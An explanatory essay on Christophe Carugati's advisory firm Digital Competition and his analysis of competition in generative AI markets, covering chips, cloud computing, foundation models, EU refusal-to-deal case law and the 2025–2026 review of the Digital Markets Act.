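# Christophe Carugati's Digital Competition and its work on AI and competition law

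## What Digital Competition is and the laws it writes about

Digital Competition is a small European research and advisory firm that studies how competition law applies to digital markets. Christophe Carugati, a scholar of law and economics, founded it after leaving the Brussels think tank Bruegel at the end of 2023. He writes there about large online platforms, mergers between technology companies, and generative AI, which includes systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code.

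Competition law prohibits firms from colluding, abusing a dominant position, or merging when that would weaken competition. Generative AI is a hard case for enforcers. A handful of companies supply most of the chips and cloud computing that AI developers need, and some of them also own the search engines, operating systems and office software through which people come across AI products. But the market is young, and newcomers have done well in it. Governments have to decide whether their existing laws are enough and whether to act before any harm appears. Carugati has written about these questions since 2023, and he usually advises authorities to study the market first.

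### Carugati's path to the firm

Carugati trained in law and economics. Bruegel's profile page *Christophe Carugati* lists a double bachelor's degree from the Toulouse School of Economics, master's degrees in business law and in law and economics, and a doctorate from Paris II University on big data and competition law.

He then worked as a senior policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a US technology think tank run by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). His ITIF profile page, *Christophe Carugati*, lists two sets of comments to the European Commission from February 2021. One supported the EU's draft Data Governance Act as a way to increase data sharing, but called for clearer wording so that data protection and competition rules would not stop firms from sharing data. He returns to the concern that overlapping rules interfere with each other throughout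 his later work. In June 2022, writing for Bruegel, he proposed a practical arrangement for regulators with overlapping powers to exchange information and divide up cases.

Carugati was an affiliate fellow at Bruegel and also taught a competition law seminar to master's students at Lille University. Most of his Bruegel papers deal with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the 2022 EU law that imposes obligations in advance on the largest online platforms. He wrote about who should enforce it, which firms it would cover and how they could comply. From 2023 he also wrote a series of papers on generative AI.

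The new firm was active within weeks of his departure. *The Generative AI Challenges for Competition Authorities* (Carugati, 2024), published in that year's first issue of the journal *Intereconomics*, uses figures from January 2024 and lists Carugati's affiliation as Digital Competition in Nice, France. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, places the firm in Brussels.

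### A firm, and what is known about its money

CEPA calls Digital Competition a "research and advisory firm". The firm publishes policy papers, consultation responses and forecasts, as think tanks do, but an advisory firm sells expertise to clients, generally owes them confidentiality, and need not have a board or colleagues who review a paper before publication. This difference matters to anyone weighing the firm's advice. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank in the usual sense, and its website has pages on its team, board of directors, members, and policy on transparency and independence, so outsiders can look up who is responsible for its work. Digital Competition's best-known publications carry only Carugati's name, and the footer of its 2025 advice to the Commission gives his personal address at the firm as the contact.

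Little public information is available about the firm's income. Carugati's biographies at CEPA and CERRE list no funders, clients or employees, but short biographies seldom do, so the omission isn't evidence for or against corporate backing. According to the funding note in the 2024 article, ZBW, the German economics library that publishes *Intereconomics*, paid for open access. This doesn't show who, if anyone, paid for the research. Slightly more information is available about his time at Bruegel, where his profile linked to a declaration of interests for 2021.

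CERRE's profile page *Christophe Carugati* credits him with "impartial, high-quality research", which is the closest thing to a mission statement. Speakers and contributors usually supply such texts themselves, so it is safer to treat the phrase as an aim than as an independent assessment.

In *Digital Competition's Submission to the Commission Public Consultation*, Carugati (2025) describes the work as an "evidence-based assessment" that draws on public information, existing literature and confidential interviews. The interviewees included two interested third parties, two national competition authorities and one company that the DMA regulates, all of whom came forward after he published an open call for contributions on 17 March 2025. The submission does not identify the company or which points came from it. Carugati takes no position on whether the regulated companies have complied with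 the law, and he does not evaluate the legal reasoning behind the Commission's decisions. This keeps him out of live disputes, but it also means that the submission cannot settle whether enforcement has been too hard or too soft.

### What it publishes and who uses it

The firm publishes in several formats, including simple reference material such as the January 2024 infographic *Competition Authorities Are Studying Similar Digital Markets*. Its tracker, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, collects competition authorities' studies of the technology, and Carugati cited it in his own work in July 2025. His 2024 article already listed authorities in the UK, Portugal, India, Hungary, the EU and the US that were watching the field, with France about to join them. Network Law Review's *A Database of Antitrust Initiatives Targeting Generative AI*, which the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel compiled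 with two students, is an academic counterpart to the tracker. It includes any initiative that at least mentions generative AI, even if the authority's main subject is something else.

Comments are short pieces on a single proposal. One, from February 2025, is *Should France Mandate Gatekeepers to Notify Mergers?* ("Gatekeeper" is the DMA's name for a company subject to its obligations.) Authorities normally review only mergers above certain size thresholds, so a large platform can buy a promising startup without review if the startup's sales are too small. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, consulted on three ways to close this gap. It could gain a power to call in individual deals below the thresholds, require companies with market power, including DMA gatekeepers, to notify their deals, or rely on existing antitrust law after a deal had closed. Idri and Relange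 (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, report that respondents broadly favoured the call-in power and heavily criticised the notification duty for the legal uncertainty it would bring. In its statement of 10 April 2025 after the consultation, *Opérations de concentration sous les seuils*, the authority promised further work on a balanced reform.

Digital Competition also publishes longer documents that cover the whole field. On 20 August 2025, Carugati released his first *Digital Competition Outlook*, a twelve-page forecast for the year ahead, which the advertising trade press covered. According to PPC Land's *Digital competition expert outlines four key priority areas for 2025-2026* (2025), the forecast's four priority areas are AI, digital competition regimes, digital mergers and European competitiveness.

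Much of the AI chapter is about agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight and that may come between today's platforms and their users. Carugati sees a risk that a dominant platform could cut rival agents off from the inputs or distribution they need, that a dominant agent could exploit its position, and that agents acting for different sellers could tacitly collude, keeping prices high without any agreement to do so.

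On mergers, he points out that partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers often fall below the thresholds for review, and that technology companies increasingly buy AI firms mainly for their staff. By then, authorities had found no competition problem in either kind of deal, but he expected them to examine such deals more closely as they grew. The chapter on competitiveness is about how widely firms use AI. In 2025, 18% of European firms reported using it, against an EU target of 75% for 2030.

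The *Outlook* is meant for government agencies, technology companies and law firms. These are the organisations most likely to hire a competition adviser, so the free forecast is presumably also a way to attract clients.

The submission of 10 September 2025 is the most substantial of these documents. Carugati wrote it for the Commission's first review of the DMA. It covers how the Commission chooses the companies it regulates, how it makes them comply and how it works with national authorities. Each part sets out the facts, then gives criticism and recommendations. Annexes list the designated companies, the acquisitions they have reported and the investigations so far.

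Other participants in the debate use his work, sometimes for ends he might not share. In March 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, answered a Commission consultation on competition in AI. Its *Competition in Generative AI* (2024) cites his *Intereconomics* article for the point that a model with more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, can learn more from data but also needs more chips, cloud capacity and data. Carugati's article makes that point and adds that more parameters make a model more expensive. The institute went further, arguing that the cost is prohibitive for many small firms and startups and warning of a winner-take-all market. It did not adopt Carugati's conclusion, in the same article, that there was no substantive evidence of a few large platforms controlling AI models.

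### Competition law and the Digital Markets Act

Officials of the French competition authority described ordinary competition law to a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Their work is based on two articles of the EU treaty and on the control of mergers above certain thresholds. One article prohibits cartels and other restrictive agreements. The other prohibits abuse of a dominant position, though holding such a position is legal. The officials stressed that both prohibitions are broad, since the treaty gives only a few examples and leaves the rest to authorities and courts.

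Lawyers call this ex post enforcement, because the authority steps in after it suspects a breach and then has to prove it. That can take many years. The Commission opened formal proceedings in 2010 over Google's favourable treatment of its own shopping service in search results. It fined the company in 2017, and the market had changed considerably by the time the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

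The DMA was the EU's answer to cases like that one. It is an ex ante law, meaning its obligations bind a company before anyone has shown harm. A search engine under the DMA may not rank its own services above those of competitors, and the Commission does not have to prove that doing so damaged anybody. The law has two stated goals, contestability (rivals can realistically enter and challenge the incumbent) and fairness towards the businesses that depend on a platform. Acting early makes the law rigid. Legislators have to guess which services and practices will matter, and a rule written for search engines may fit an AI assistant badly or not cover it at all. The law firm Hausfeld accepts in *Regulating artificial intelligence* that ordinary competition law is more flexible where AI does not fall neatly into the DMA's categories, though it wants the Commission to test fully how far the DMA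 reaches.

Those categories, called core platform services, are the kinds of service the law can apply to. They include search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, online advertising and cloud computing. Generative AI is not listed as a separate category. A company becomes a gatekeeper when the Commission designates it for one or more listed services. The obligations then apply to those services and anything built into them, including AI features.

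The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company must notify the Commission when it meets these thresholds, but it may argue that the service is still not an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The Commission then has 45 working days to decide, or up to a year if it opens a market investigation. According to a Commission document in the register of the Council of the EU, Apple notified the Commission on 27 November 2025 that Apple Ads and Apple Maps met the thresholds, and argued in the same filing against their designation. The Commission can also remove a designation, as it did for Facebook's Marketplace.

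In 2025, Carugati gave the number of gatekeepers as seven in the *Outlook* and eight in the submission three weeks later. Seven was correct at the time: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. He probably counted designation decisions in the submission, since Apple received a second one in 2024 for the iPad's operating system. He uses the figure to argue that the law falls mainly on American companies. This argument holds with the correct count, because six of the seven are American or American-owned.

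The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) is more tailored. It lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designate a firm and then write rules for that firm alone, a power the CMA has had since 1 January 2025, as A&O Shearman's *Antitrust authorities intensify digital market regulation and enforcement* notes. The United States has no federal counterpart to either law and relies on antitrust cases brought after the fact, which its agencies generally have to win in court.

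### Foundation models

Much of the argument about AI under these laws concerns foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can use to build many different applications. A company that wants a legal research tool or a customer service chatbot usually pays for access to an existing model or adapts an open one, which is far cheaper than training its own. Many businesses may therefore come to depend on a few suppliers, which is why authorities took an interest so early. Linklaters' *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI* dates the first wave of scrutiny to the CMA's review of foundation models in May 2023. In July 2024 the CMA, the Commission and the two US antitrust agencies issued a joint statement on competition in the field.

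Carugati divides the market into a value chain, in which applications are built on computing resources, data and models. A company can be strong at one stage and weak at another, so each stage needs its own evidence. For example, a finding that chips are scarce does not show that models are scarce.

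## His analysis of generative AI markets, 2023 to 2024

Carugati developed his view of AI markets in three Bruegel working papers published in 2023. *Antitrust issues raised by answer engines*, published in June, is about chatbots such as ChatGPT, which reply to a question directly where a search engine returns links. *Competition in generative artificial intelligence foundation models* followed that summer and covers the models behind the chatbots. *The competitive relationship between cloud computing and generative AI*, published in December, covers the data centres where those models run. In his 2024 *Intereconomics* article, Carugati draws on all three papers to advise authorities.

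He found that a few firms controlled chips and cloud computing, while competition in models and data was lively. A company that wanted to develop a model therefore faced "low or surmountable" entry barriers. His figures describe the market as it stood several years ago.

### Chips and cloud computing

Training a model takes a huge number of calculations, and graphics processors (GPUs) can run many of them at once. Carugati put Nvidia's share of the GPU market in 2022 at 82%, with AMD and Intel at 9% each. His cloud paper gives Nvidia 88% for the same year, citing the same stock-statistics website. Both figures cover all stand-alone GPUs, including those in gaming computers, whereas AI developers mostly need the kind built for data centres. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and the technology researcher Jai Vipra cite a bank's estimate that Nvidia had 98%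 of that narrower market in early 2024. Carugati's figures therefore probably understated the concentration, although he concluded that entry barriers in chips were high.

Nvidia's chips were also scarce in 2023, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could not make enough of them. France's competition authority had found that the largest cloud companies got privileged access to some equipment because they bought so much of it. Carugati argued that even a temporary shortage could do lasting damage, since AI developers would go to the cloud companies that had chips and might stay with them afterwards. By early 2024 he was citing new AI chips from AMD and Intel and in-house designs at Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, but he left open how much pressure these put on Nvidia.

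In the first quarter of 2023, Amazon had 32–34% of the world cloud computing market, Microsoft 23% and Google 10%, or about 65% between them. Carugati still called the sector competitive, because it was growing by 20% a year and large and small providers kept launching AI services. That isn't strong evidence, since a market can grow quickly while becoming more concentrated. Biglaiser, Crémer and Mantovani, in *The Economics of the Cloud*, report a significant increase in concentration.

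Carugati took lock-in seriously. Cloud companies attract customers with free credits, then may charge them to move their data out or make their services hard to combine with a rival's. Partnerships with AI developers could make this worse. Microsoft had invested more than $11 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and was its exclusive cloud host. Anthropic had deals with both Amazon and Google, which worried Carugati less because neither was exclusive. In *FTC Cloud Solicitation for Public Comments* (2023), the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the large technology companies, started from the cloud firms' dominance of infrastructure and traced its effects through the rest of the AI industry.

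### Models, data and the Koala argument

The case for easy entry rests mainly on models. Carugati listed ten notable language models from ten developers, half of them open-source, so outsiders could download and modify them. By January 2024 Hugging Face, a website where developers share their work, hosted more than 477,000 open models and 99,000 open datasets. A newcomer could rent computing power, use published research and skip the most expensive stage by fine-tuning an existing model, or training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset.

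His main example is Koala, a chatbot from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) describes how they fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on conversations collected from the web. The training took six hours and cost less than $100. In their user study, Koala's answers tied with or beat ChatGPT's in over half of cases. Carugati inferred that developers could enter the market without much money, and that good open data could make up for not having the large platforms' huge proprietary datasets.

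The $100 covered only the last step, however, because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA. Training a leading model from scratch costs far more. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Koala also could not have entered the market as a product, because Hugging Face's *Koala* page restricts it to academic research, subject to LLaMA's licence and to OpenAI's terms for data generated by its models. Carugati's own table lists LLaMA as non-commercial.

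The data argument has a similar weakness. Koala learned partly from ChatGPT, the closed model it was compared with, because its training data included ChatGPT conversations (European Open Source AI Index, *Koala*).

Koala does show that adapting a model is cheap once somebody else has built a good one and given it away. That may be all that matters to a company that wants a customer service chatbot, but it is little evidence of how hard it is to become a supplier of the underlying models. Carugati partly allowed for this by describing the barriers as relatively low unless a developer wanted to build a large model on its own hardware.

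The count of 477,000 covers all uploaded models, many of which are little-used variants of a few originals. At the end of 2023, according to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI took 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft 30%, and OpenAI's models powered both companies' products. But spending shares leave out models that people use for free. In 2024, Carugati himself wrote that competition between similar models needed proper study, with data on performance and user preferences.

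Carugati changed his view of data between the papers. In 2023 he wrote that Google and some others benefited from their vast proprietary data, though rivals could get around this. In 2024 he saw no evidence that the large platforms' models had this advantage. He cited Koala again, but his better argument was that Google's and Meta's models did not clearly outperform those of newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which would be odd if the platforms' data were decisive.

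Others at Bruegel reasoned similarly. Bruegel's *What should be done about Google's quasi-monopoly in search?* presents research by Bertin Martens according to which chatbots do not depend on network effects, where a service improves as more people use it. Korinek and Vipra agree that these effects are weaker than for digital platforms, but they expect proprietary data to become more valuable as publishers close their sites to AI developers. They cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software.

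### The case for expecting concentration

Korinek and Vipra first argue that training a model has a large fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs little, so the developer with the most customers can have the lowest cost per customer. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years, and spending on it about threefold a year. If these costs rise faster than revenue, the market can support fewer and fewer developers.

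A developer with the best model can use it to speed up its own research and reach the next model sooner, and this feedback loop might put it permanently ahead. Companies that own chips, cloud services or popular software could also favour their own models and shut others out.

Part of this argument challenges Carugati's main evidence of healthy competition, which was new entrants and frequent launches. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, which went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before a few companies came to dominate. A market that is about to tip can therefore have many new entrants and frequent launches.

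Carugati's 2023 description of the market for models held up well over the following year. Korinek and Vipra's own paper contains evidence he could use in reply to them. Their first draft, from September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and users preferred the top-ranked model to the runner-up only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had also cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months. In *Digital Empires Reinforced*, Głowicka and Málek counted 11 startups that had each raised at least $100 million by February 2024, and found that several models performed about equally well.

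Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) is closer to Carugati's view. It accepts that intense competition could last, but warns that chokepoints, such as access to a user's own history with a service, might need targeted rules.

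AI investment has since grown far beyond the sums in his papers. Goehsl (2026), in *What if disruption really happens*, puts the large technology companies' AI investment for 2025 at more than $300 billion. Newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic did keep up with the platforms, which fits his account of the market, but both had billions of dollars from large technology companies. A new company could hardly follow the same path on a small budget, so the barriers to entry for developers of leading models are better described as "surmountable" than "low".

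### The harms he foresaw

Carugati expected competition problems mainly from firms that were already dominant in another market. Such firms can use their strong position in one market to gain an advantage in another, which is called leveraging. They can do this by ranking their own services above those of rivals (self-preferencing), making customers take one product to get another (tying), or selling products together (bundling). EU competition law prohibits these practices only if they could shut out rivals and the harm outweighs any benefits.

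He based his AI scenarios on past cases. In 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had broken the law by including its media player in Windows, and a company could now do the same with an AI assistant. Google had favoured its own shopping service in search results, and could favour its own chatbot in the same way. In a third scenario, a company that dominates office software could win cloud customers by requiring outside developers to use its preferred AI model and offering that model only on its own cloud.

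Carugati expected generative AI to disrupt search first. He called the shift from search engines to answer engines inevitable, even though Alphabet's chairman had said that running an answer engine cost ten times as much. No firm had market power in answer engines yet, and he warned authorities against distorting a market that worked. He still thought intervention "more likely than not", because authorities would want to stop the search incumbents from taking over the new market. Bruegel's later working paper *The challenge of AI encroachment into online search and advertising* (2025) finds that AI answers are eroding the dominance of search engines, which fits his forecast.

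He also worried that if users read a generated answer and never click through to its sources, publishers would lose advertising income to the answer engine that used their work. The Commission had raised a similar concern in 2012 about Google copying reviews from rival sites, but never publicly resolved it.

His last concern was collusion. Firms can use software to carry out a price-fixing agreement, as two British sellers of posters did, or rely on the same pricing program. Economists had shown in simulations that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Carugati thought language models might do the same, or might pass confidential business information from one user to another. He presented this as a possibility, since no economic study had yet tested whether language models would collude.

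### Refusal of access and the Android Auto ruling

A company that controls an important AI model could also refuse to let competitors use it. Dominant firms are normally free to choose whom they deal with, so EU courts have set strict conditions for finding a refusal unlawful. Carugati gives four:

- The input is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.
- The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition in another market.
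- The firm has no objective justification.
- If intellectual property rights protect the input, the refusal prevents a new product for which there is potential demand.

An AI model would usually fail the indispensability test, because developers can switch to another one. Carugati gives a hypothetical exception in which Microsoft requires anyone building AI applications for Windows or Office to use OpenAI's GPT, then denies GPT to developers whose applications compete with its own. GPT would then be indispensable, because Microsoft's rule would have removed the substitutes. The refusal could eliminate all competition in AI applications for Windows and Office, and Microsoft would struggle to justify it, since it would still give access to developers who were not competitors.

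Carugati does not apply the new-product condition to this example, though it could be the hardest to meet. He had discussed the condition in connection with a real dispute from March 2023, when Microsoft reportedly threatened to cut off search engines that used data from its Bing index to build their own chatbots. Carugati thought that if intellectual property rights protected the index, the search engines would probably lose, because Microsoft already offered an answer engine and theirs would not be new. A company offering a rival to Microsoft's AI assistant might face the same objection. He suggested that such a company could still argue that Microsoft was discriminating unlawfully between developers.

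The Court of Justice relaxed the test in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Italy's competition authority had fined Google more than €102 million for refusing to make an Italian app for finding electric car chargers work with Android Auto. The ruling, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), drops the requirement of indispensability where a dominant firm built a platform for others to use as well as itself. It is enough that access would make the app more attractive to consumers. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that the older case law concerned a distribution network that a firm had built for its own use, whereas a digital platform exists for third parties to access.

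The Court also lowered the standard for proving competitive harm. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access*, an authority now has to show that the refusal hindered competition, whereas before it had to show that the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition. The platform owner can still refuse if access would endanger security or is technically impossible. Otherwise, it must develop a technical solution within a reasonable time and may be entitled to payment for it.

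Under this ruling, a developer in Carugati's Microsoft example could challenge its exclusion from Windows directly, without having to prove that GPT was indispensable, because Windows is open to outside developers. The Bing dispute might also end differently. Carugati had thought a complaint would probably fail because Google and others ran answer engines without Bing's data, so some competition would survive. That would no longer be a complete defence if the courts treated the index as a platform and found Microsoft dominant.

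The Android Auto ruling continued a trend Carugati had pointed out in 2023, when he noted that judgments on telecoms networks and new Commission guidance had made indispensability less important. Italy's competition authority has since relied on the ruling in its case against Meta over rival chatbots on WhatsApp.

### What he advised authorities to do

The 2024 article ends with four recommendations. Authorities should cooperate internationally, ideally through joint studies, because AI markets cross borders and separate inquiries waste resources. They should study chips and cloud computing first, since everything else depends on them, and closely monitor search and online advertising. They should work with the regulators responsible for data protection, intellectual property and AI. And they should use formal enforcement powers, or seek new ones, only when necessary and after studies have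 revealed gaps.

In 2024, Carugati told authorities to resist calls for quick intervention, a more cautious position than he had taken a few weeks earlier. In December 2023, he had identified two gaps in EU rules. The first was in merger law, which covers a partnership only if one company gains control of the other. German law also covers deals that give one company only a material competitive influence over the other. He suggested that the Commission adopt the German approach if it wanted to review AI partnerships, but doubted that catching a few harmful deals would justify the extra reviews in every other industry. The second gap was in the rules on moving AI services between clouds, which he wanted the Commission to spell out under the Data Act, an EU law on data sharing and cloud switching. For imminent risks, he also recommended interim measures, which are temporary orders that an authority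 can impose before it finishes a case.

Both positions have some merit. Carugati himself says that a chip shortage or an exclusive partnership could lock customers in before a study was finished. But an authority that had acted in 2023 on the belief that OpenAI's lead was permanent would have misjudged the market in 2024.

His call for regulators to work together came partly from a worry about the EU's AI Act, which was then close to adoption. The draft placed extra duties on the most powerful models, and he noted that these might apply only to GPT-4. Lawmakers had published no assessment of how this would affect competition. He suspected that some of them wanted to spare European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which would make the threshold for these duties a tool of industrial policy. He also feared that the growing number of AI rules would favour companies with large legal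 departments. Carugati did not estimate whether the burden of the extra duties on the leading developers would outweigh the protection they gained from general compliance costs.

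## Should the Digital Markets Act cover AI? His 2025 advice and what followed

In July 2025 the Commission opened a consultation for its first review of the DMA, with a separate questionnaire on AI. Carugati replied in September, advising it to keep watching AI markets before adding AI to the law. The review came out in April 2026 and left the law unchanged. But the Commission had already begun applying existing rules to AI, and that summer it ordered Google and Meta to open their products to rival AI assistants.

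Carugati's confidential interviews contribute little to his argument on AI. One national authority expected more AI features to appear in designated services and wanted a systematic study of them. For the rest of his argument, he relies on published work, chiefly two opinions from the French competition authority and a July 2025 CERRE paper by Zach Meyers and Marc Bourreau. He advises the Commission to rely on existing rules for now, but because he refuses to judge compliance, he does not examine whether gatekeepers follow those rules when they add AI to their products.

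### What the law already covers

The European Commission's question-and-answer document *DMA Review* confirms that the rules for a designated service also cover AI features within it. An AI summary on Google's results page therefore falls under the rules for Google Search. The Act does not cover ChatGPT, because OpenAI was not among the seven gatekeepers.

The Commission could bring a stand-alone AI service under the Digital Markets Act by designating it in an existing category, such as virtual assistants. If the service fits none of them, legislators would have to create a new category. According to a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a company cannot become a gatekeeper for its AI alone unless the service fits a listed category, however large the company grows. Scholars disagree about whether a broad reading of the categories would cover such services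 or whether the EU needs to amend the law.

Carugati's executive summary groups cloud computing with generative AI as a possible extension of the DMA's scope. The DMA already listed cloud computing, so the Commission could designate a cloud provider without changing the law.

### The case for waiting

Carugati starts from the purpose of the DMA. Recital 15, in the law's preamble, is about companies whose position is entrenched and durable, or likely to become so in the near future. Even a very large company may not meet this description if its customers switch easily and rivals keep overtaking it.

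But the recital also gives the Commission a reason to act early, since it covers positions that are not yet entrenched but are likely to become so. The DMA has a lighter regime for such cases, under which the Commission can impose only the obligations needed to stop a company from becoming entrenched by unfair means. Carugati does not discuss this option in his recommendations. It is open only for services already on the DMA's list, so an AI service would first have to fit one of the listed categories.

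He then argues that generative AI does not meet the test. Authorities had raised early concerns, but he says recent studies suggest that the harms have not appeared and the markets are still competitive. He cites only one such study here, by Meyers and Bourreau, though his own earlier work reached a similar view of AI models.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, gave the Commission the opposite assessment. In *Open Markets Submits Review of the Digital Markets Act*, it describes mounting evidence that rivals cannot effectively challenge the leading companies in cloud and AI, and says a few technology giants control scarce resources.

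Both descriptions could be accurate, because they concern different parts of the AI value chain. Carugati's evidence is strongest for models, where newcomers have done well. It is weaker for computing resources, as he acknowledged in 2023. He offers little evidence about distribution, meaning the phones, messaging apps and search engines through which people find an AI assistant. A developer with an excellent model can still fail if the owner of a popular platform blocks the developer's assistant.

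Carugati also argues that extending the DMA to a market that has no entrenched companies could distort competition without enough legal or economic justification. For example, an obligation designed around today's chatbots might suit one business model and burden another that would have served users better.

Waiting is also risky, because a company can entrench its position while the Commission gathers evidence. The Open Markets Institute argued after the review that an ex ante law should limit the growth of gatekeepers' power in these markets, not only deal with it afterwards. Lawmaking would add to the delay. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026), the Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, the law entered into force in November 2022, and the first gatekeepers had to comply fully only in March 2024. If a new AI category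 took as long, the rules would start to bind more than three years after the Commission proposed them.

Carugati's test partly answers this objection. He would allow a new category once there was clear evidence that a specific AI market was likely to become entrenched, so the Commission could act before that happened. He would limit the category to the services most prone to consolidation. But he names no market share, level of switching or date at which monitoring should end. Without such a threshold or deadline, the Commission could keep monitoring indefinitely and still be following his advice.

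### AI agents and the existing categories

AI agents are harder to fit into the DMA's service categories than chatbots are. Carugati reports a concern that the current list does not fully cover them, citing *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a July 2025 CERRE paper by Friso Bostoen and Jan Krämer. An agent that books a holiday might search the web, operate a browser, compare hotels and make the payment. It would resemble several listed services at once, and the category chosen matters because some obligations apply only to certain kinds of service.

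The virtual assistant category may fit agents better than this suggests. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests or questions and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. An agent that books hotels seems to meet this definition, but it is less clear whether a chatbot that only writes answers does.

The thresholds and obligations, which lawmakers wrote with older voice assistants in mind, may be the bigger difficulty. An AI service can have tens of millions of users without having 10,000 businesses that count as its business users. Supporters of reform therefore want the Commission to change how it measures the size of virtual assistants. When the Commission published its review, it had not designated any company in this category.

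Carugati recommends that the Commission examine whether the DMA's obligations help or hinder innovation and competition in AI, and whether new practices create new risks. It could then use a market investigation, a formal inquiry under the DMA, to decide whether to add, adapt or remove obligations. As of July 2025, it had never used such an investigation to revise them. The Commission can update some obligations itself after an investigation, but removing an obligation or adding a category of service requires new legislation.

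Other respondents wanted to go further. BEREC (2025), the body of EU telecoms regulators, favoured a "targeted adaptation" of the DMA to deal with new challenges. In *Our submission to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2025), Open Future accepted that the DMA could already deal with AI inside a designated service, but proposed extending the law.

Others think the DMA already burdens AI too much. Carugati reports that Apple delayed the European launch of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, over concerns about the law's interoperability obligations, which require gatekeepers to let other companies' products work with their own. He also reports complaints from gatekeepers and trade associations that some obligations are expensive to meet and that few third parties use the opportunities they create.

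These are real drawbacks, but the evidence for them is one-sided. Apple had an interest in blaming the law for the delay, and a delay at Apple doesn't show how much rival developers gained from access to its systems. Low use of a new right is hard to interpret after a year or so, since developers need time to build products around it. Carugati's proposal to remove obligations whose costs significantly outweigh their benefits is sensible in principle, but applying it would require much better measurements than he had.

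According to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act*, the Commission sorted the responses to its AI consultation into three groups. Some respondents thought firm enforcement of existing rules would be enough, some wanted to extend the DMA, and others warned against intervening in a sector they considered highly competitive. Carugati's advice combines the first and third positions. He accepts that the existing rules apply to AI inside designated services, and he wants strong evidence before extending the law further.

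### Cloud services and access to models

Carugati makes a separate argument for cloud computing, where he accepts that authorities have found more to worry about, including concentration, software licensing, free credits and the fees for moving data out. But France's competition authority concluded in 2023 that the EU's Data Act might deal with many of these problems better. The Data Act covers every cloud provider, large or small, and has rules on switching, interoperability and transfer fees. Carugati wanted the Commission to find out first whether that law and ordinary competition law were enough.

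The Data Act began to apply on 12 September 2025, two days after he sent his submission, and it does not fully ban switching charges until January 2027, so a proper assessment could take years. CISPE, which represents European cloud companies that compete with the American ones, argues in *Principles, not Shopping Lists, Needed for DMA to be Effective* (2025) that European providers could not wait that long because their share of the market had halved in four years to 13%. CISPE has an obvious interest in tighter rules for its members' rivals.

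On 18 November 2025, ten weeks after Carugati's submission, the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure under the DMA. In a third investigation, it is examining whether the DMA can deal effectively with harmful practices in cloud computing, which could lead to changes in the DMA's obligations. Carugati had recommended this kind of inquiry for AI.

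In June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers. TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, a Chinese news report, summarises the reasoning. Neither service met the DMA's size thresholds, but the Commission found that both had long held strong positions and that customers faced high switching costs. It also found that AI tools had become decisive when businesses chose a cloud provider, and that much of the growth from AI demand stayed with these two companies.

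These findings are relevant to Carugati's own test because they describe positions that look entrenched and durable. They also bear on his view of model-as-a-service, in which a cloud company offers developers access to several firms' AI models. In 2024, the French authority had advised the Commission to monitor these services and consider whether to designate some providers as gatekeepers. Carugati agreed with monitoring them but thought designation was premature, because developers could instead use Amazon's Bedrock, go directly to the company that made a model, or download an open model from a site such as Hugging Face.

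His alternatives often still depend on the same large cloud companies, because a developer who downloads a model needs computing power to run it and often rents that power from them. Designating AWS might also bring Bedrock under the DMA, if the Commission treated Bedrock as part of the cloud service.

Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted the designations and planned to adopt them that month. The Commission appears not to have made a final decision by early December. If it designates them, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply.

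Competition may not be the Commission's only motive. Slaughter and May's *Cloud and AI in focus for DMA* identifies digital sovereignty, or less dependence on foreign technology, as its underlying aim in both cloud and AI. Carugati's test of whether a market is entrenched does not cover this political goal.

### The April 2026 review

In its report of 28 April 2026, the Commission concluded that the DMA "remains fit for purpose" and needed no revision. It added no AI category and kept the criteria for designating gatekeepers. But it made AI and cloud computing priorities, and identified concerns about access to operating systems, data and cloud services, and about gatekeepers favouring their own AI products.

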